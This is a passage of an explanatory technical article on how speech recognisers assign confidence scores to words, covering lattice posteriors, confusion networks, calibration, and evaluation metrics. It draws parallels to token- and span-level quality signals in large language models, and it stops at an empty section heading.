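# What Word Confidence in Speech Recognition Implies for Local Quality Signals in Language Models

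## What is a word confidence score, and what would match it in a language model?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognisers, convert speech into text. They make mistakes, so since the 1990s many have attached a confidence score from 0 to 1 to each word. The score is meant to give the probability that the word is correct, which is how Gillick, Ito and Young define it in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*. It has to be computed from the recogniser's own workings, because nobody has a correct transcript to compare with when the recogniser is in use.

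Large language models write text one token at a time, and a token is often a piece of a word. Their mistakes also occur at particular points in the text, such as a wrong date or a slip in the middle of a calculation. A local quality signal is a score attached to a token, a span or a step rather than to the whole text. Speech researchers have worked with such signals for about thirty years, and the two technologies have recently converged. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compares 86 recognisers, with figures that run to March 2026. Six of the ten most accurate on short English recordings use a pretrained language model to write out the text.

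Word confidence has had three main uses. The simplest is flagging errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, built an editor that underlines every word below a confidence threshold to show people correcting the transcript where to look. The second is choosing training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, describe how developers send low-confidence utterances to human transcribers and add high-confidence ones directly to the training data, with the recogniser's own text as the label. The third is steering a dialogue. When a telephone service has low confidence in a city name, it can ask the caller to confirm it. Fabian (2008), in *Confidence Measurement Techniques in Automatic Speech Recognition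 and Dialog Management*, notes that too many such questions make the conversation frustrating and too few lead to misunderstandings.

### How a recogniser chooses its words

A classical recogniser, in Fabian's account, cuts the recording into windows of 20 to 40 milliseconds and reduces each to a list of acoustic features. Call the whole sequence of features $X$ and a candidate word sequence $W$. An acoustic model supplies $p(X|W)$, the probability of these sounds if someone had spoken $W$. A language model supplies $p(W)$, the probability of the word sequence before any sound comes in, which in the older systems came from counts of short word sequences in a large body of text. Bayes' rule combines the two:

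$$p(W|X) = \frac{p(X|W)\,p(W)}{p(X)}$$

The recogniser searches for the $W$ that makes this largest. Since $p(X)$ is the same for every candidate, recognisers leave it out to save computation. The resulting score ranks the hypotheses (the candidate texts) but doesn't measure how probable each one is. Suppose the best hypothesis scores $10^{-400}$ and the runner-up $10^{-402}$. If there are no others, the best one has a 99% chance of being right. If a thousand more hypotheses each score $10^{-401}$, the best one still scores $10^{-400}$, but its chance of being right falls to about 1%. Fabian adds that the search always returns a best hypothesis, even when what the speaker said is not among the candidates. To turn the score into a probability, one has to divide it by $p(X)$. The classical way to estimate $p(X)$ was to add up the scores of the hypotheses in a lattice, a graph of the alternative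 words the recogniser considered.

Many newer recognisers use a single neural network to convert audio to tokens. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, score a word by averaging the probabilities of its emitted tokens. Softmax probabilities are at least on an absolute scale, but each describes the choice of one token given the audio and the tokens before it, and Jia and Van hamme report that they typically overstate certainty.

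### Which words count as wrong

To test any of these scores, researchers need to know which words the recogniser got right. They line up its hypothesis with a correct transcript of the recording, called the reference. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the standard program for this, sclite. It looks for the way to turn one text into the other with the lowest total penalty, counting 0 for a matching word, 3 for an insertion or deletion, and 4 for a substitution.

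In this example, a speaker says "the train to Leeds leaves at nine", and a recogniser writes "the train to leads leaves nine now". The confidence scores in the last column are invented.

| Reference | Hypothesis | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | correct | 0.98 |
| train | train | correct | 0.97 |
| to | to | correct | 0.95 |
| Leeds | leads | substitution | 0.60 |
| leaves | leaves | correct | 0.90 |
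| at | (none) | deletion | none |
| nine | nine | correct | 0.55 |
| (none) | now | insertion | 0.40 |

The word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of reference words, here 3/7, or 43%. On the short English recordings of the Open ASR Leaderboard, the best recogniser averaged 5.42%. Only words in the hypothesis can have a score, so the missing "at" has none, and we could find only two of the three errors even with perfect scores.

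The labels depend a little on the procedure. This alignment has a total penalty of 10. Pairing "at" with "nine" and "nine" with "now", as two more substitutions, would bring the total to 12, so sclite uses the first alignment. If every kind of error had a penalty of 1, the two alignments would tie, and "nine" could be labelled correct or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues accept that some words next to real errors will be mislabelled this way, and expect it to matter little in a large dataset. NIST's rules also let transcribers list alternatives where the speech is ambiguous, so that "what are" and "what're" both count as correct.

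### How to measure a score

Suppose the editor flags every word that scores below 0.70, which here means "leads", "nine" and "now". Precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong, here two of three. Recall is the share of wrong words that are flagged, here two of two, not counting the deletion. Raising the threshold tends to increase recall and lower precision, so researchers also use measures that cover all thresholds.

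The ROC area (from "receiver operating characteristic") is the chance that a random correct word scores higher than a random wrong one. The example has five correct words and two wrong ones, which make ten pairs. The correct word scores higher in all except the pair "nine" and "leads", so the ROC area is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Error-side average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve when wrong words are the class to detect. One ranks the words from the lowest score to the highest, notes the precision at each wrong word, and averages those values. Here the wrong words are "now", ranked first (1/1), and "leads", ranked third (2/3), so the average is 0.83. Malinin and Gales (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* that guessing gives an average precision equal to the error rate, which here is 2/7, or 0.29.

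The area under the precision-recall curve depends heavily on whether the target is correct words or wrong ones. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, computed it both ways for the same scores, on audiobook speech with a word error rate of 2.7%. The result was 99.21 out of 100 for correct words and 21.55 for wrong words. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because random scores would have reached about 97. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, similarly find that the area under the ROC curve is unreasonably high when almost every word is right. For wrong words, the area that random scores would reach changes with the error rate, so results from an easy and a hard test set are not comparable.

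All these areas depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave the areas unchanged, but the scores would no longer match how often the words are correct. Calibration is the agreement between scores and frequencies: of the words scored 0.8, 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across bins of words with similar scores, weighted by the number of words in each bin. With one bin below 0.70 and one above, the example has gaps of 0.18 and 0.05 and an expected calibration error of 0.11. Jia and Van hamme put more weight on the worst bin, because the many easy words dominate the average.

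Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) responds to both order and calibration, and it was the speech community's agreed measure for a long time. In the notation of Li and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{NCE} = \frac{H(c) - H(c,p)}{H(c)}$$

where $c$ stands for the correct-or-wrong labels and $p$ for the scores. $H(c,p)$ is the average penalty the scores incur: a correct word with score $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, and a wrong word costs $-\log_2(1-p)$. $H(c)$ is the penalty for giving every word the average accuracy.

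If 10% of the words are wrong, $H(c)$ is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$, or 0.469 bits per word. A recogniser that scores every word 0.90 has this same average penalty, so its NCE is 0. If it scores every word 0.99 instead, the penalty is only 0.0145 bits for each correct word but 6.64 bits for each wrong one, and the average rises to 0.677. The NCE is then (0.469 − 0.677) / 0.469, or about −0.44. Neither set of scores separates right words from wrong ones, so the drop is due entirely to overconfidence. Perfect scores give an NCE of 1, and there is no lower limit in principle. In practice, according to NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy*, sclite replaces a score of 1 with 0.9999999, which limits the penalty for one wrong word to about 23 bits.

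### The counterparts in a language model

| In a recogniser | In a language model | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability or entropy | Token probability or entropy | The choice of the next token, given the text so far |
| Posterior probability from a lattice or a list of the N best hypotheses | Agreement among resampled answers | How much weight the competing outputs carry |
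| Trained estimator | Trained detector, including process reward models | A second model's prediction of correctness |
| Confidence as a filter on training data | Token-level reward | What training should reinforce |

Token probability carries over unchanged, since a language model computes the same softmax. Entropy, $-\sum p \log p$ over the whole vocabulary, is low when one token dominates and high when the probability is spread out. Malinin and Gales relate entropy to the chance of an error at this position, and token probability to the chance that this particular token is the error.

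Measuring agreement among resampled answers roughly substitutes for the lattice, because it brings the alternatives back into consideration. One asks the model the same question several times and measures how closely the answers agree. Answers can have the same meaning in different words, so semantic entropy, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reviews, first groups answers that entail each other and then takes the entropy over the groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a variant for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, which counts the answers in each group instead. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three another, the entropy is 0.88 bits; if all ten agree, it is 0. The score applies to a whole answer, so using it to locate an error requires breaking the text into claims and testing each one.

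In speech recognition, a trained estimator is a separate model that predicts whether each recognised word is correct. *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues) is an early example, which used a neural network to combine several sources of evidence about a word. A similar recent method for language models is the detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which gives each token of a solution a score from 0 to 1. Unlike in a word confidence score, high values mark likely errors, and neighbouring tokens above a threshold form a flagged span. Process reward models score whole steps of a solution, so they need text that divides cleanly into steps.

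The token-level reward, which gives each token its own training reward instead of giving one to the whole answer, is the loosest match. A confidence filter keeps or discards an utterance, while a reward raises or lowers the model's own probabilities at each token, so an error in the signal directly affects the model's behaviour.

### Three differences

Speech has one correct transcript, apart from small variations such as "what're" for "what are", while text generation usually has many correct wordings. A model that could open a sentence with "Canberra" or "The capital" may give either one a modest probability, even though neither is a mistake. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* makes the general point that a token's probability mixes variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning. Having many valid wordings also makes errors harder to label. Malinin and Gales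 worked on both translation and speech but tested token-level error detection only on speech, because aligning a translation with a single reference marks valid rewordings as errors.

A recogniser also has a recording, on which it conditions every word and which a person in doubt can replay. The sound also carries information about the speaker, the noise and the microphone. Malinin and Gales give this as the reason unfamiliar input was easier to detect with their speech models than with their translation models. A language model that answers from memory has only the text of the question. Min and colleagues had to use other language models to produce their labels. Four critic models marked the errors in the training data, and two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, supplied the ground truth for the tests, so a detector's measured precision and recall partly reflect its agreement with those two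 models.

Lastly, a language model's later text builds on its earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy at a fixed later turn of a long task fell as the share of mistakes in earlier turns grew, including in larger models. A recogniser also conditions on its earlier tokens, but the audio for the next word can still correct its course. Errors are also harder to define when later text depends on what came before. A transcriber can judge "nine" regardless of whether "Leeds" was right, but a step of a proof may follow correctly from a false line above it, and whoever labels the data has to decide whether that step counts as an error.

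## How does a lattice of alternatives give each word a probability?

A recogniser's search score becomes a probability when divided by $p(X)$, the overall probability of the sounds. The total score of all the paths through a lattice serves as an estimate of $p(X)$, and a word's probability is the share of that total that belongs to paths containing the word. Wessel, Macherey and Schlüter (1998), in *Using word probabilities as confidence measures*, proposed using this posterior probability directly as the confidence score, partly to spare callers of automatic inquiry systems unnecessary questions. *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* by Wessel, Schlüter, Macherey and Ney (2001) gives the fullest account of the method.

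To work well, the idea needed a rule for deciding which parts of the lattice count as the same word and a correction to the scale of the acoustic scores. *Search*, RWTH Aachen's own summary of the project, lists both among the problems the group studied.

### Forward and backward sums

In a lattice, each node is a point in time, and each edge represents one word with a start time and an end time. The score of an edge is its acoustic probability multiplied by its language model probability. A path from the first node to the last is a complete hypothesis, and its score is the product of its edge scores.

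In an invented example, a recogniser produces a lattice with four paths. Two of them read "the ship sank", with scores of 0.008 and 0.004, and differ only in when "ship" ends, which is at window 40 of the recording in the first and window 46 in the second. The other two are "the sheep sank", which scores 0.005, and "the chip sank", which scores 0.003. Dividing each score by the total of 0.020 gives probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20 for the two "ship" paths, 0.25 for the "sheep" path and 0.15 for the "chip" path.

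Real lattices contain too many paths to list them all, as we can in this example. The 2,427 lattices for one test set of telephone conversations contained about $10^{81}$ paths. The forward-backward algorithm computes the same sums in two sweeps over the edges. The forward sweep computes the total score of all partial paths from the start to each node. For each edge arriving at a node, the algorithm multiplies the edge's score by the total at the node where the edge starts, then adds the products. It processes the nodes in time order, so it has already computed the totals it needs. The backward sweep works the same way from the other end, computing the total score of all partial paths from each node to the end.

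Any way of reaching an edge can combine with any way of continuing after it. The posterior probability of an edge $e$ is therefore

$$p(e|X) = \frac{F(e)\,s(e)\,B(e)}{p(X)}$$

where $F(e)$ is the forward sum at the node where the edge starts, $s(e)$ is the edge's score, and $B(e)$ is the backward sum at the node where it ends. The forward sum at the last node covers every complete path, so it serves as $p(X)$. The backward sum at the first node has to come to the same number, which gives programmers a convenient check on their code.

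| Edge | Windows | Forward sum | Score | Backward sum | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0–20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| ship | 20–40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| sheep | 20–40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| ship | 20–46 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| chip | 20–46 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| sank | 40–80 | 0.026 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.65 |
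| sank | 46–80 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.35 |

The forward sum of 0.026 at window 40, for instance, is 0.10 × 0.16 for "the ship" plus 0.10 × 0.10 for "the sheep". The example is simplified because it gives "sank" the same score after "ship" as after "sheep". A real language model would usually give it different scores, so the lattice would need separate nodes for the two histories.

Every path has exactly one edge at each moment of the recording, so the posteriors of the edges covering that moment add up to 1. At window 43, these edges are the longer "ship" (0.20), "chip" (0.15) and the earlier "sank" (0.65).

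### Adding up copies of the same word

The best path gives the text "the ship sank", and its edge for "ship" has a posterior of 0.40. The third path has the same word in almost the same place, on an edge with a posterior of 0.20. A user who wants to know whether the speaker said "ship" doesn't care whether the word ended at window 40 or 46, so the useful figure is the sum, 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60.

Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues found that the single-edge score was barely better than tagging every word as correct. Real lattices contain many copies of a word with slightly different start and end times, which split the word's probability. A correct word with a total probability of 0.95 might be spread over ten edges, the best of which has 0.15. A wrong word with a single edge of 0.15 would get the same score. The single-edge score thus depends heavily on how many copies the lattice contains, which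 has little to do with whether the word is right. Since most recognised words are correct in an ordinary test, the best threshold for such a score flags almost no words as wrong.

The 2001 paper compares three ways of adding up the copies. The simplest adds the posteriors of every edge that carries the same word as the recognised edge and overlaps it in time. This did clearly better than using the single edge on all five test corpora, but the sum can exceed 1, so it is not always a probability. Suppose the recognised text has one "very", from window 20 to 45, with a posterior of 0.40. Another path, with a probability of 0.35, has "very" twice, from 10 to 30 and from 31 to 50. Both overlap the recognised word, so the sum is 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.10.

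The other two rules avoid this by adding only edges that cover the same moment. One uses the middle window of the recognised word. The other tries each window within the word and keeps the largest sum:

$$C_{\max}(w) = \max_{t}\ \sum_{e:\ \mathrm{word}(e)=w,\ t \in e} p(e|X)$$

Here $t$ runs over the windows of the recognised word $w$. Both rules give 0.75 for "very", the combined probability of the two paths. The rules can differ when a copy starts too late or ends too early to cover the middle window, because the middle-window rule drops that copy and the maximum may still include it. For "ship", all three rules give 0.60.

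### Scaling the acoustic scores

An acoustic score is a product over many windows, so the scores of two similar paths can differ by a large factor. If two paths have log scores of −1000 and −1010, the better one is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable, and the posteriors are 0.99995 and 0.00005. Each word on the best path then gets a score close to 1, whether it is right or wrong. Multiplying both log scores by 0.1 first changes them to −100 and −101, which gives posteriors of 0.73 and 0.27. In neural models, the same operation is called softmax temperature.

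The correction makes sense because the acoustic model treats neighbouring windows as independent evidence, although they contain much the same sound. If ten successive windows each favour "ship" over "sheep" by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, the model multiplies the factors to get odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the ten windows carry only as much information as one, the odds should be 2.7 to 1, which is what scaling by 0.1 gives.

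Recognisers already contained a partial remedy. Developers multiply the log of the language model probability by a constant, the language model weight $\lambda$, because otherwise the acoustic scores would swamp it. Multiplying the language model by 12 or dividing the acoustic scores by 12 gives the same ranking of paths, so for the search it makes no difference which one they do. For posteriors it matters a lot, since only the division flattens the distribution. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, tuned the scales on separate data and got the best results by leaving the language model as it was and dividing the acoustic scores by its usual weight. Without a smaller term for pronunciation variants, their estimate is

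$$\log p(W|X) = \log p(W) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log p(X|W) - C$$

where $C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their weight of 12 means an acoustic scale of about 0.083. Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues recommend 0.05 or 0.06, again with the language model at close to 1.

The scale can also be too small. At 0.001, the two paths above would have posteriors of 0.5025 and 0.4975, and the recording would have almost no influence. The posterior follows from Bayes' rule, but getting a usable value requires tuning the scale on transcribed speech.

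### How well the scores tagged errors

The Aachen group tagged each recognised word as correct or wrong by comparing its score with a threshold chosen on separate data. The tagging error is the share of words with the wrong tag. The baseline tags every word as correct, so its error is the number of substitutions and insertions divided by the number of recognised words.

On all five test corpora in the 2001 paper, lattice posteriors had the fewest tagging errors, 19% to 35% fewer than the baseline. The corpora were Dutch calls to a train timetable service, spontaneous German conversations from the Verbmobil project, American business news read aloud (counted as two corpora, with vocabularies of 20,000 and 64,000 words), and American broadcast news. If 20% of the baseline's tags are wrong, a reduction of this size leaves 13% to 16.2% wrong. Even with this gain, most of the errors remain, either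 as wrong words that pass the threshold or as correct words that it rejects.

The group also tested two scores that are not probabilities. For acoustic stability, the recogniser produces alternative texts, typically 100, with different weightings of the acoustic and language models. A word's score is the share of those texts in which it still appears. Hypothesis density is the number of lattice edges that span the same stretch of time as the word, on the assumption that many competitors indicate doubt. It ignores how probable the competitors are, so a word at 0.97 with three competitors at 0.01 has the same density as a word at 0.25 with three competitors also at 0.25. An earlier paper, *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (Wessel, Macherey and Ney, 1999), found that posteriors clearly outperformed both scores on three corpora.

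### Lists instead of lattices

One can also compute a word's posterior from an N-best list by adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses that contain the word and dividing by the total for the whole list, which replaces $p(X)$. Mangu and colleagues give an example with ten hypotheses for a speaker who said "I'm doing fine". Seven of them, with a combined probability of 0.49, contain "doing". Leaving out alternatives makes the remaining words look more certain: all ten hypotheses add up to only 0.79, so normalising over this list alone would raise the score for "doing" to 0.62.

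Longer utterances make the problem worse. If each word has two plausible candidates, an eight-word utterance has 256 possible texts, which all fit in a list of 300, but a 17-word utterance has 131,072. A lattice stores the alternatives for each stretch of speech once and lets them combine, so it can cover many more texts in the same space.

Studies disagree on how much this matters for confidence scores. Wessel and colleagues (1999) got better results from lattices than from N-best lists, as did the 2001 paper. Lv, Wang and Lu found almost no difference in a Mandarin study, *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, which has the same title as the Aachen paper. They also used the scores for speaker adaptation, in which a recogniser adjusts its acoustic model to a new speaker, using its own transcripts as labels. The recognition error without adaptation was 45.62%.

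| Confidence score | Tagging error | Recognition error after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None (accept every word) | 49.62% | 37.55% |
| Acoustic score | 33.44% | 39.06% |
| Lattice posterior | 18.82% | 36.64% |
| N-best posterior | 18.43% | 36.83% |

Lv and colleagues conclude that the lattice did best on both tasks, but in their figures the N-best list has slightly fewer tagging errors. The lattice's 62% relative reduction is far larger than the Aachen figures. The baseline here was wrong about nearly half the words, which left much more room for improvement.

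The adaptation results come from only 60 sentences by six speakers, so the small differences mean little. Still, filtering with the acoustic score gave a worse recogniser than using every word. A filter discards correct words along with wrong ones, and if the score is weak, losing the correct words may do more harm than removing the wrong ones does good. RWTH Aachen reports that adaptation filtered by lattice posteriors reduced the word error rate on spontaneous German speech from 22.6% to 21.5%.

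The size of the lattice also affects the quality of the scores. In *Impact of word graph density on the quality of posterior probability based confidence measures*, Fabian, Lieb and colleagues (2003) varied the number of alternatives in lattices for two corpora of spontaneous German and found that denser lattices gave significantly better scores. Developers who want a fast recogniser on a small device may therefore get worse scores, because they save time by keeping few alternatives.

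### Confusion networks

Overlap in time is a rough way to decide which edges compete. Mangu and colleagues developed a more thorough method that turns the whole lattice into a confusion network, which is a row of positions, each with a set of competing words and their probabilities.

Their aim was to reduce the word error rate. The usual search picks the most probable complete text, which minimises the chance of any error in the sentence but not the number of wrong words. In their ten-hypothesis example, the most probable text is "I do inside", at 0.16, and all three words are wrong. "By doing fine" has a probability of only 0.11, but just one of its words is wrong. Its words have posteriors of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.28, which add up to 1.22 expected correct words, compared with 0.79 for "I do inside".

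The algorithm first removes edges with very low posteriors, below 0.001 in the experiments. It then groups edges that have the same word and start and end times, and merges these groups step by step. It never merges two groups if some path goes through one and later the other, since words that follow each other in a sentence can't be alternatives.

The first round of merging joins copies of the same word. The similarity of two groups is the largest value, over pairs of edges, of

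$$\mathrm{overlap}(e_1,e_2)\; p(e_1)\; p(e_2)$$

where the overlap in time is divided by the sum of the two lengths. The two edges for "ship" last 20 and 26 windows and share 20, so their similarity is 20/46 × 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.035. The algorithm merges the most similar groups first, and "ship" ends up with 0.60.

The second round joins different words that compete for the same position. It scores each pair by multiplying the two words' posteriors by their phonetic similarity. "Ship" and "sheep" have three sounds each and differ in one, so their phonetic similarity is 1 − 1/(3 + 3), or 0.83. Multiplying this by their posteriors, 0.60 and 0.25, gives 0.125, the highest score of any pair, so they merge first. "Chip" joins them next. The finished network has "the" at 1.00 in the first position, "ship" at 0.60, "sheep" at 0.25 and "chip" at 0.15 in the second, and "sank" at 1.00 in the third.

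If some paths have no word at a position, the word probabilities there add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of no word. A confusion network can therefore show possible deletions, which scores on recognised words cannot. In the earlier example of "leaves at nine", a position with 0.60 for no word and 0.40 for "at" would show where a word might be missing.

Taking the most probable entry at each position reduced the word error rate on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, from 38.5% to 37.3%. The share of sentences with at least one error rose slightly, from 65.3% to 65.8%, as expected from a method that no longer optimises for whole sentences. An N-best version of the same method reached a word error rate of 37.9%. Mangu and colleagues then used lattice posteriors to choose among the texts in the N-best list, which gave 37.6%. They could therefore attribute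 about half of the lattice's advantage over the N-best list to better probabilities and half to the larger choice of texts. On broadcast news, where utterances averaged 17 words instead of 8, the N-best method reduced the error rate only from 33.1% to 33.0%, while the lattice method reduced it to 32.5%.

Removing the phonetic term from the grouping left the word error rate unchanged. Removing the times raised it by about 0.15 percentage points, and using times estimated from the number of sounds in each word restored the original result. Removing the posteriors from the similarity measures had a larger effect, raising the error rate to 37.6% and deletions from 1,837 to 2,165. Without the posteriors, an unlikely edge could cause a bad merge early, which blocked the right one later.

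These results bear on text generation, where no recording fixes a word's position. *Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation* (Ueffing, Macherey and Ney, 2003) computed word posteriors for translations from lattices and N-best lists. This required choosing which candidate sentences count in favour of a word, which timing largely settles in speech. Suppose one candidate begins "On Monday we can meet" and another "We can meet on Monday". If the word must appear in the same position, the second sentence doesn't count in favour of "Monday" in the first. If it can appear anywhere, the second sentence counts, but the rule doesn't distinguish between two uses of the same word.

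### When every alternative contains the same error

Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues report a failure that no choice of summing rule or scale can fix. If a wrong word is on every path through the lattice, its posterior is exactly 1, because the posterior divides by the total for the lattice and every path in that total contains the word. In the ship example, "sank" has a probability of 1.00. It would still score 1.00 if the speaker actually said "sang" and the recogniser dropped that word early in its search or never had it in its vocabulary. Resampling a language model gives the same false certainty when every answer repeats the same mistake.

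When every path contains the same wrong word, scaling doesn't lower that word's probability, because it only moves probability between paths. A threshold doesn't remove the word either, because it has the highest possible score and passes any threshold that lets some words through.

In Mangu and colleagues' statistics for Switchboard, a quarter of the positions in the confusion networks had only one candidate, and it was correct 97% of the time. Wrong words without a competitor made up about 0.75% of all positions, a small part of the errors in a recogniser with a word error rate above 37%. Another quarter of the positions had two candidates, and the better one was correct 90% of the time. Most errors were at positions with more candidates, where a posterior can at least be low.

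Those lattices were very large, however, averaging 1,350 edges per spoken word. A smaller lattice has more positions with a single candidate, and it loses correct words as well as wrong ones.

A milder form of the problem is more common. Even the best possible path through the Switchboard lattices had a word error rate of 9.5%, so for many errors the correct word was not available. If a speaker said "sang" and the lattice has only "sank" and "sunk", the two wrong words share all the probability. "Sank" might get 0.80, which is lower than 1 but still far too high.

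### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A lattice always leaves out some alternatives, so its posteriors tend to be higher than the actual share of correct words. Evermann and Woodland (2000) corrected this with a decision tree, which sorts words into groups by a series of threshold questions. They trained the tree on speech with known transcripts. Each word's new confidence score is the share of correct words in its group.

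In an invented example, a recogniser gives 600 words a posterior of 0.95, and 510 of them are correct. It gives another 400 words a posterior of 0.70, and 200 of them are correct. The tree replaces each posterior with the fraction of words in that group that are correct, so 0.95 becomes 0.85 and 0.70 becomes 0.50. This raises the normalised cross-entropy from −0.01 to 0.12. The ranking of the words by confidence doesn't change, so all of the improvement comes from calibration.

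Evermann and Woodland achieved better normalised cross-entropy than the Cambridge group's existing evaluation systems on broadcast news and telephone conversations. They also reduced the word error rate by building the posteriors into the search.

A tree that uses only the posterior cannot find the wrong words that every alternative contains, because it groups them with the correct words that also have a posterior of 1. If 97% of that group is correct, as at the Switchboard positions with one candidate, every word in it gets a confidence of 0.97. This matches the group's accuracy, but the 3% of words that are wrong get the same score as the rest.

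## How do recognisers without a lattice score their words?

A lattice stays small because its paths can merge. If a language model uses only the previous two words, "a cat sat" and "the cat sat" give the same predictions for what follows, so the two paths can share a node. End-to-end recognisers, which are built as a single neural network, usually condition each token on all the earlier ones. "A" and "the" then leave the network in different states, so the paths can't merge. Prabhavalkar, He and colleagues (2020) explain in *Less Is More* that the search therefore produces a tree. With two candidates at each of five positions, a lattice can need as few as 10 edges, while a tree has 62, and the network has to compute every branch. In their experiments, the search kept at most ten partial hypotheses, and these tend to become more alike as an utterance gets longer.

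Developers can get a lattice back by shortening the network's memory. Prabhavalkar and colleagues trained a recogniser limited to the last four tokens, which let them merge paths that shared those four. It made no more errors than the original. On one test set of Google recordings, the word error rate of the best available path fell from 1.1% to 0.7%, so the lattice contained more of the right words. Merging paths in the original network, as an approximation, worked about as well. Prabhavalkar and colleagues mention word confidence as a possible use of these lattices.

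A recogniser without a lattice can score its words with the probabilities that its network already computes. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a greedy approximation, used because calculating word posteriors over all the hypotheses would take too much computation.

### Four formulas

At each step, the network computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

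$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The simplest confidence score is the probability of the emitted token. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

If the top token has probability 0.70 and one other token has 0.30, the entropy is 0.61. If three other tokens have 0.10 each, the entropy is 0.94, although the top probability is the same.

Tsallis entropy has an extra parameter $\alpha$, which controls how much the unlikely tokens count:

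$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\left(1-\sum_v p_v^{\alpha}\right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. When $\alpha$ is below 1, small probabilities count for more. If a token has probability 0.97, the remaining 0.03 may belong to one other token or be spread evenly over thirty. Ordinary entropy is 0.13 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. With $\alpha = 1/3$, the values are 0.45 and 4.48, so the second case looks ten times as uncertain as the first, instead of less than twice.

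Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number $\tau$ before the softmax. The same result follows from the probabilities alone:

$$p_v(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}} = \frac{p_v^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p_u^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 2$, probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. Raising the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it increases the entropy of such a distribution.

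Temperature scaling can change how the words in a transcript rank by confidence. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.60 with forty rivals at 0.01, and another has 0.55 with a single rival at 0.45. The first has the higher score at $\tau = 1$, but at $\tau = 2$ it falls to 0.16 and the second to 0.53. Temperature scaling can therefore improve the ROC area as well as calibration, unlike a correction that adjusts the finished word scores without changing their order.

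### Why training makes the probabilities too high

In training, the penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, even if the correct token already ranked first. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, the remaining way to reduce the penalty is to raise its confidence. In the extreme case, described by Mattei and Loureiro, every answer in a dataset is right, so lowering the temperature always reduces the penalty and the best temperature is zero. The trained network then gives similarly high probabilities on new recordings, where some of its answers are wrong.

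More training can make a model's confidence scores less reliable even as its answers improve. In an image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied, the average log loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

During training, the decoder usually receives the correct earlier tokens, but in use it receives its own output. Li, Qiu and colleagues note that this makes its calibration after a mistake uncertain. They also compared an end-to-end recogniser with a classical one of similar accuracy, keeping only utterances above a confidence threshold. As the threshold rose, the word error rate of the remaining utterances fell steadily for the classical system. For the end-to-end system, it jumped at high thresholds because some of the highest-scoring utterances were transcribed wrongly.

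Label smoothing, a common training technique, holds token probabilities down by setting the target for the correct token to something like 0.9 instead of 1 and spreading the rest evenly over the vocabulary. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found that this consistently makes right and wrong predictions harder to separate, because it lowers the top logit more when the prediction is likely to be right. Consistent with this, when Li, Qiu and colleagues trained a speech recogniser without label smoothing, the area under the precision-recall curve for correct tokens rose from 0.976 to 0.985 on clean recordings. But the word error rate also rose, from 7.5% to 10.6%.

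### From tokens to words

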